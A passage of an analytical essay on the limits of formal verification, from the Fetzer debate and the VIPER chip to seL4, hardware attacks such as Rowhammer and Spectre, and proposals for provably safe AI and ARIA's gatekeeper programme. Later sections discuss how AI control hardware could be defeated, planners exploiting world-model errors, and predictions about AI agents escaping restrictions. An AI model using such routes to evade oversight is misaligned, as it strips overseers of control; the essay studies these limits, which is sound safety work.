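Fetzer's objection differed from an earlier one by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading and discussing it, and that nobody would do this for long, boring proofs about programs. Proof assistants have since largely resolved that earlier objection, because a small program can check every step. But they do not resolve Fetzer's, because even a perfectly checked proof is still about an abstract object.

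Ten verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a position that nobody held in a furious letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs, and that his reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, another founder of the field, did hold the position. He denied having called verification useless, and said only that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform.

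Other replies dealt with the argument itself. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reviewed them for mathematicians:

- Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young argued that verifiers could describe a computer down to its logic gates, where the remaining gap was too small to matter. To deny any connection between a physical AND gate and the mathematical AND function, they wrote, was to deny that physical science was possible.
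- Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. Verifiers had oversold their work, and Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the reasons for believing that it works. They thought a proof could show only that certain kinds of error are absent.
- Barwise himself, a logician, thought that both sides tended to confuse a model with the thing it describes, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification". He saw verification as applied mathematics, which always depends on how well a model fits, and thought that models of computers fit better than most because people design computers.

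The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by leaving out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that restoring them did not resolve the dispute, because "environment" could mean either a program's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. In an online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. They still disagreed about how much the gap mattered, which neither side could settle in general because the answer depends on the property being proved. A physical AND gate settles on the value that the mathematical function gives, so the model is good enough for a proof about results. But in a masked circuit, the gate's output can switch several times before it settles, and the power this uses can reveal a secret. The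 same model is therefore not good enough for a proof of secrecy.

### The VIPER microprocessor

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed the 32-bit VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. The designers kept it simple so that verifiers could prove it correct. It had no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an error.

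The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level gave the effect of each instruction on memory and the visible registers. The major-state level broke each instruction into a sequence of events. The block level described components such as the arithmetic unit, and the last level described individual logic gates. Avra Cohn at Cambridge worked on the upper levels and RSRE on the lower ones.

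| Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Major states against top level | Machine-checked proof | Complete |
| Blocks against top level | Machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Gates against blocks | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |
| Chip against gates | Tests on finished chips | Evidence, not proof |

Cohn's completed proof took six months and more than a million inference steps. It exposed errors in the major-state model, including a check for illegal instructions that examined the previous instruction instead of the current one. The chips did not have these errors, and the manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents. This was lucky for VIPER's users, but it shows how weakly the proof was connected to the chips. At a later stage, Cohn accidentally swapped two line names while turning a diagram into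 logic. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and only found the mistake later, by unsystematic inspection.

The proofs also left out some of the features that mattered most for safety. The top-level specification did not cover an operator resetting the chip or the memory failing to respond in time, so the proofs had to assume that neither occurred.

The promotional material was less careful, and one leaflet claimed "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip or a designer's intentions. Verifiers can only compare a description of one with a description of the other, and no proof can check that either description is accurate. She thought such an abstract proof still contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems, and she warned that claims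 of proof could be catastrophic if people took them as assurance against design failure.

Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament, records that a defence minister expected the armed forces to start receiving critical equipment that used VIPER in the early 1990s. Windley (1990) cited a press report that VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian company developing railway signals, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. The company also threatened Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER under licence from the ministry. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the affair, Charter itself sued the ministry but went into liquidation in 1991 before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof.

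NASA commissioned a review of VIPER from Computational Logic, an American verification company. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They compared it unfavourably with the FM8502, a processor verified at their own company, so they were not neutral. But Cohn had already said much the same about her own work on VIPER.

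Most of what Brock and Hunt criticised was fixable. They asked for a complete proof at every level, a single logic throughout and a proper definition of integer arithmetic. These fixes would not have justified the leaflet, because even a finished proof would have ended at a description of the gates. VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepted this in his foreword to their report, writing that Fetzer was right about physical devices and that "ultimately physics makes its own rules". His team guarded against physical failure in other ways, such as running chips in pairs that checked each other and commissioning a second gate-level design in a different technology.

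### Removing assumptions, and the fine print

The seL4 developers accept the logical part of Fetzer's argument but are more optimistic about what verification can achieve. The seL4 Foundation considers it possible in theory to remove every assumption on its list. Other groups have verified assembly code and the low-level management of hardware, and the seL4 team has verified an earlier version of its boot code. Combining all this in one framework is still a serious scientific problem. The Foundation accepts that even then, some bottom-level assumptions about the physical world would always remain, and people would have to check them by other means.

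Removing an assumption usually means replacing it with one about a lower level. The time-protection proofs, for example, replace the assumption that timing does not matter with the assumption that a particular instruction resets the processor core. This is progress because an engineer can test an instruction more easily than a general claim about timing.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, explain why an attack on a verified system does not refute its proof. A proof is deductive, so its conclusion follows from its premises and no observation can change that. The claim that a real system is secure is inductive, so it rests on observations and new ones can overturn it. Rowhammer made the claim about real machines doubtful, but the theorems about seL4 are still true.

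Murray, who led the seL4 confidentiality proof, was also describing his own experience. In 2012 his team warned about registers that the kernel fails to clear, and within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found a real leak of almost exactly this kind on the Arm platform they had verified. Some Arm instructions use a piece of processor state called the exclusive monitor, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs. The team then used a model of the whole Arm instruction set to look for other state they had missed.

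Murray and van Oorschot also show that a model can be wrong without causing harm. The Arm manual leaves the results of some instructions unknown, and one formal model represents every unknown result by the same fixed value. Real processors almost certainly behave differently. The difference hardly matters for a proof that programs cannot read each other's memory, but a verifier could also use the model to prove that an instruction's unknown result is always the same, which would be false of real chips. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the property being proved.

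A proof's assumptions have been compared to the fine print of an insurance policy, which customers may not read until they make a claim. A Google search in February 2018 returned more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Experts also find the details hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading verification researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

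Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions is false, and say that nobody knows how to measure this. Part of the answer, from the hardware attacks, is that the loss depends on how many theorems rely on the false assumption. For seL4, a Spectre leak affects only confidentiality, but Rowhammer threatens every theorem.

Cormac Herley and van Oorschot drew the distinction between deductive and inductive claims in a 2017 paper on whether security research is a science. They thought a formal guarantee was useful because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. They also criticised security claims that no evidence could refute, such as the claim that a system must have a certain feature to be secure. Refuting that claim would require a system known to be secure without the feature, and no observation can show that a system is secure, although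 one successful attack shows that it is insecure.

Assumptions about hardware can pass this test if verifiers state them precisely. Hardware-software contracts are precise enough that the testing tool Revizor has refuted some of them. The claim that hardware "works correctly" is much harder to test because it doesn't specify which observations would count against it.

### Cartwright's shielded machines

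In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright offers an explanation of why mathematical laws fit some physical things so well. She argues that the regular behaviour scientific laws describe occurs mostly inside what she calls nomological machines. These are stable arrangements of parts, shielded from outside interference, that behave the same way each time they run. A weight falling in a vacuum obeys a simple law. Cartwright contrasts this with a banknote blown around a city square, an example she takes from Otto Neurath, and doubts that physics has a model that could predict where it will land.

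Many scientists and philosophers reply that the laws of physics also hold in the square but are harder to apply there. The argument about computers does not depend on who is right, because a physicist who believes that electromagnetism holds everywhere can still agree that "a stored bit keeps its value" is true only inside a working memory chip.

Cartwright's examples do not include processors, so applying her idea to them is an inference. A processor running within its operating conditions seems to fit. Its parts are fixed, its clock leaves enough time for the slowest signal, and its power supply keeps the voltage within limits. Under those conditions it does what the ISA describes. When an attacker lowers the voltage or fires a laser at the chip, the shielding fails and so does the regularity, as we would expect from her account.

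Rowhammer fits this idea less well, because the machine's own permitted operations cause the disturbance, and the voltage, temperature and speed can all be normal. Engineers could save the idea by adding a condition that limits how often a program may activate a row. But they did not discover the need for this condition until memory began to fail, and the limit for a single row changes unpredictably.

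Spectre and power analysis do not fit Cartwright's account at all, because the processor does exactly what the ISA describes throughout the attack. Her shielding keeps outside influences from disturbing the machine. Confidentiality also requires keeping the machine's effects from reaching an observer, and a processor can be perfectly regular while its timing and power use reveal a key.

An attacker also differs from the wind in Neurath's square by looking for the gap in a shield. Engineers can design for the disturbances that normally occur, but an attacker will search for the rare ones.

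### Logic and frequency

Fetzer's central claim is a point of logic. A theorem about a model implies something about a chip only if the chip fits the model, and no proof can establish that it does, however detailed the model is. Smith's claim that every model omits something is nearly as certain, since a model that omitted nothing would be no simpler than the thing it models. Neither claim establishes how often an omission will matter. We can learn that only by investigating real machines.

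The two parts can be put together in one inequality. If a theorem is valid, the property can fail on the real machine only if at least one of the theorem's n assumptions is false. So:

P(property fails) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + … + P(assumption n is false)

If six assumptions each had a 1 per cent chance of being false, the property would have at most a 6 per cent chance of failing. That bound follows from logic, but the probability for each assumption has to come from observation. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can estimate these probabilities well without a great deal of data. Engineers can measure how often cosmic rays flip bits, but the chance of an attack depends on what attackers know and want. After researchers published Rowhammer, attackers could deliberately make the assumption about memory false in chips that had not changed.

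So far, the details that the ISA leaves out have rarely affected whether seL4 computes the right result, but they affected confidentiality on every processor in the 2014 and 2018 tests of seL4's timing channels.

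## What does the record predict for safety proofs about AI and the physical world?

Judging by the record, when a safety proof about the physical world fails, the error will usually be in the world model, the formal description of the environment that the proof relies on. Machine checking makes an error in the proof itself unlikely. How often the model will be wrong depends on what it describes. A proof about a lock or a chip needs a model of something people built to a plan, while a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone needs a model of people, and perhaps of their bodies and societies too.

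### Hardware that refuses to break the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the most sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the best tool people have for controlling an AI system more intelligent than themselves, because even such a system cannot prove a false theorem. AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary software, with a machine-checkable proof that the software meets a specification. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, and one existing checker is 300 lines long.

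Provably compliant hardware would run only software that had such a proof. It would also control physical devices, so a DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety. An AI chip might work only in permitted places, or only while a regulator kept sending it short-lived digital tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this hardware's guarantees to "immutable laws of physics" and write that breaking a rule would be "provably physically impossible".

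They take hardware attacks seriously, including one in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. They want chips that inspectors can check, sensors for effects such as heat and radiation, and devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering. They also want proofs that a device detects "*every* physically possible attack", but they list this as an unsolved problem, along with bounding the error in any mathematical model of a physical system.

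Earlier attempts to detect tampering show how hard it is to do. Plundervolt got past the memory checks in Intel's SGX, and Battering RAM got past AMD's startup checks. Both times, the designers had anticipated one attack but missed a closely related one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite SGX as an example of secure hardware already on the market, although researchers had extracted keys from it about four years earlier.

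Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. But the theorem applies to a real chip only if the axioms describe the chip correctly. A Rowhammer attack can violate a property that has a proof, and a property without one may still hold in practice because the axioms may allow behaviour that the real machine never shows.

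### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The next year, Tegmark and Omohundro were among 17 researchers who proposed a broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

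They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
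| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The hardware model behind seL4, the probing model for masked circuits, and the activation thresholds in Rowhammer defences are all closest to level 3, so their failures provide little direct evidence about level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

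They write that some verified systems "have been hacked by compromising physical properties of the underlying hardware". They cite a review of Rowhammer research, but the best-documented cases are the ARMv7 hypervisor, Sancus and VRASED, whose proofs relied on inaccurate models of caches or timing. Like *Provably safe systems*, they propose building upwards from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof and a way to reveal tampering.

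They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they say, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot makes one decision a second for a day, or 86,400 decisions, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance, ε, of being wrong each time. The probability that the model is right all day is then at least about 92 per cent. It is hard to find an ε that still holds when someone is trying to make the model wrong. Before Rowhammer became known, an engineer who had measured memory errors under normal use would have chosen an ε far too small for a machine under attack.

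Dalrymple and colleagues further argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs a more complete model than an attacker, because a verifier has to be right about every route, including those nobody has tried. An attacker needs to be right about only one route and can often test it first. The people who glitched the Xbox 360, for example, could keep trying until the attack worked.

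Their remaining answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is a strong point. Because seL4's developers had published their assumptions, anyone could see in 2018 that Spectre threatened confidentiality but not functional correctness. Users of an ordinary kernel had no such list. However, a written assumption can still be imprecise, and "the hardware works as the model predicts" covers many separate claims.

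They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if observations contradicted the model. A self-driving car can't just turn its controller off, so the backup would have to bring it to a safe stop. This approach would help with failures that cause a visible disturbance before they cause harm, but it would do little about a leak like Spectre, which changes nothing that the victim program can detect.

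### What ARIA is now paying for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has been working on these ideas since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, planned to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that would check the AI's actions against a world model. ARIA hoped that working examples in safety-critical industries would persuade others to require gatekeepers.

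ARIA has since stopped funding the machine-learning part of the programme. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that its leaders thought they would probably reject every applicant, and expected commercial AI systems to gain the necessary abilities anyway. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of that month, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

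According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme has £59 million and now concentrates on tools for AI-assisted proof and on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, such as energy grids and supply chains, but let the existing projects finish. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of everyday software and hardware. So in late 2026 the programme is mainly verifying computer systems, for which world models are most accurate. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that modelling the physical world had failed.

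ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), claims that if developers can specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that it stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". The claim covers only "pure cyber", the call's term for attacks carried out by sending bits through wires. A footnote excludes physical side channels, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and deception of staff.

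Several hardware attacks contradict the claim because they fall on the wrong side of that line. Rowhammer, Spectre and Hertzbleed attackers all work through code or network requests. Elsewhere the call recognises this, warning that attackers can work at every layer beneath the verified one and that AI will make the lower layers easier to attack. ARIA wants proofs to extend down through the ISA to the circuit design. The call also says that a proof may rest on "assumptions that fail in deployment", so ARIA has asked for an independent red team to attack each verified system in every eight-week cycle.

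AI may greatly reduce the work needed to produce proofs. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a benchmark in which AI models had to write verified programs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, Dafny, and 27 per cent in another, Lean. Making proofs easier to produce would not make their assumptions more accurate. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to check.

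### What the critics say

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that people will not get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near future. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check its software, but nobody proved that it would land. He cites an analysis in which programming and software failures made up about 20 per cent of the risk on Mars missions, so perfect software would still have left about 80 per cent of the risk.

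Dickson also argues that deciding whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful could require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting conditions. Google's researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson adds that proofs about drones or DNA synthesisers would be so valuable that people would already have some if such proofs were practical.

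In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that it attacks a stronger proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The reader is right about this. Dickson also overstates the demand for certainty, since under their definition a limit on the probability of harm is enough. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, likewise asks for "quantitative safety bounds at least". But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a bioengineering agent that would judge the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

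The narrower synthesiser has a different weakness. Even if it provably rejects every sequence on a list, it will still accept a dangerous one that nobody has listed. Its world model can be nearly perfect while its specification leaves something out, as the Thule warning system left out the moon.

In an online reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points and accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. He expects the next decade to be different, because people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. This answers the argument from past use better than the argument about biology, because better mathematics makes proofs easier to find but doesn't remove the need to measure what a virus does to cells.

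Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposals for biology would require something like a thousand years of progress. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". The hardware record gives little support to this worry. Physicists already understood charge leakage, transistor delays and the response of photodiodes to bright light, but the people who wrote the models left these effects out or assumed they were too small to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues are probably right that unfinished physics, such as quantum gravity, has no bearing on present AI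 systems.

### The argument from hardware

The hardware record supports an argument about physical safety proofs, which can be set out as follows:

1. A proof applies to a real system only if the system fits the proof's model.
2. Processors and memory are unusually easy to model, because engineers build them to match a published specification.
3. Researchers still kept finding ways in which they departed from their models, sometimes years after the proofs.
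4. World models for AI safety will have to describe things that are harder to model than processors.
5. Someone, or some search process, will look for the places where those models are wrong.

Some valid proofs about AI and the physical world will fail in practice, and proofs that rely on models of biology or society will fail more often than proofs about processors.

Premise 2 is true of the results a processor computes. It is less true of timing and power use, which the ISA leaves open and which manufacturers keep changing to make chips faster and smaller. A dam or a lift changes more slowly, and its engineers add large safety margins, so for some purposes a processor is harder to model. The evidence for premise 3 is also biased, because researchers publish failures of models and rarely write about models that hold. seL4's clean record on functional correctness suggests that its model has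 been good enough for the kernel's ordinary behaviour.

Premise 4 depends on what a proof claims. A coarse claim can survive a poor model. Suppose a drone has a battery of 200 watt-hours, needs 150 watts to stay in the air and flies at 20 metres per second. It can fly for 80 minutes:

80 × 60 × 20 = 96,000 metres, or 96 kilometres

A proof that a small drone can't reach a city 1,000 kilometres away doesn't need an accurate model of its propellers, because the claim would still be true if the figures were wrong by a factor of ten. Confidentiality proofs have no such margin, because leaking even one bit of a key is a failure and an attacker can repeat the measurement.

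But a margin protects only against errors in quantities the model contains. The drone could still reach the city on the back of a lorry, or by stopping to recharge. A margin can also be too small. In Rowhammer research, ColumnDisturb affected rows that the defences didn't protect at all, and RowPress lowered thresholds so far that even a tenfold margin would not have been enough. Margins are more reliable when they rest on something like the energy in a battery than on a threshold measured under one set of conditions.

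Controlling access can also make an attacker's search harder. A locked room keeps out lasers, glitching equipment and interposers, and a machine that runs only approved code stops an attacker from running the programs that Rowhammer and Spectre attacks need. These controls suit a power station better than an AI system that writes and runs its own programs, because such a system already has the access that a Rowhammer attack requires. A language model that cannot run programs does not choose the processor's instructions, so it would be unable to carry out most of these attacks.

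Locks also don't help when the hardware is supposed to restrain its owner. Chips that enforce limits on location or computing power would have this problem, as pay-television cards and games consoles did. Owners attacked those cards and consoles for years with cheap equipment, and a company or government that wanted to evade limits on AI could spend far more.

### Search without an enemy

A search process can exploit the gap between a model and a machine without hostile intent. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described such a search in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He wanted a circuit to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using 100 cells of an FPGA and no clock. A program started with 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, scored it, and bred the next generation from the best.

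After about 5,000 generations, the circuit distinguished the signals almost perfectly. Only about a third of the cells affected its behaviour. Some of those had no wired connection that could carry a signal to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed their values. It also worked worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Engineers normally model such a chip as cells that hold 0 or 1 and influence each other through wires, and that model leaves out whatever these cells were doing. Thompson's program scored the circuits on one physical chip, so the search could use any of that chip's physical properties. He later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, which made the designs more robust.

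Thompson's search tested circuits on the real chip and found behaviour that was missing from the model. An AI system that tests its plans on a world model has the reverse problem, because it will find plans that work only in the model. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one unsafe plan in a million, and the planner considers 10 million unsafe plans because they score well on its task. About ten of them will pass, and if unsafe plans score higher than safe ones, the planner will choose one of those ten.

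Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and similarly concludes that nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, because researchers can now learn world models whose error they can measure. But they also have to measure the error on the plans that the planner prefers, which may be unlike the model's training data.

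### The cheapest way in

Attackers usually take the easiest route, and the AI-agent break-ins reported in 2026 appear to have gone through software flaws, misconfigured systems and weak network restrictions, not hardware. ARIA's call lists several software flaws that AI systems found at researchers' request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

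Evidence that AI can find hardware attacks is thinner. In 2025, Tol, Derya and Sunar described µRL, which used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to search for leaks in Intel processors. The program ran sequences of instructions on the real chip and learned which were most likely to leave traces of cancelled work. It found new sequences that leaked data on two generations of processor. Researchers built µRL specifically for this search, and using such a sequence to steal a particular victim's data takes more work. There appears to be no public case of a general-purpose AI system discovering a new hardware attack and using it against someone.

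Configuration and unverified code still offer attackers cheaper routes, so proofs may not push them towards hardware for some time.

### Predictions

These predictions are inferences from the record, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Verified software.** Before ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, an independent red team will break at least one of its systems that has a valid proof, through the specification, the configuration or code that the proof doesn't cover. This is wrong if the red team attacks all the systems and breaks none, or succeeds only by exploiting errors in proof checkers.
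2. **AI agents outside the laboratory.** Until the end of 2027, AI agents that break into systems or escape their restrictions will do it through software, configuration or people. One confirmed case of an agent using Rowhammer, speculative execution or fault injection would refute this.
3. **AI in the laboratory.** By the end of 2028, researchers will publish a new attack on a commercial processor or memory chip that a general-purpose AI system both found and turned into a working exploit. This is wrong if no such attack has appeared by then.
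4. **Chips that police their owners.** If a government relies on AI chips to report their location or refuse forbidden work, researchers with physical access will defeat a widely sold version within five years, using equipment that costs less than $10,000. A design that survives five years on sale, with its specification public and a large reward for breaking it, would refute this.
5. **Physical limits.** Proofs that rely on measured thresholds will need correcting more often than proofs that rely on limits such as stored energy. To refute this, someone could follow at least ten proofs of each kind for five years and find that the second group needed as many corrections as the first.
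6. **Biology.** Proofs that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list will arrive well before any reliable guarantee about arbitrary new sequences, which nobody will have by the end of 2030. The prediction fails if, before then, someone publishes a limit on the error in predicting which sequences are harmful, and the limit holds in independent blind tests on sequences unlike any its developers had used.
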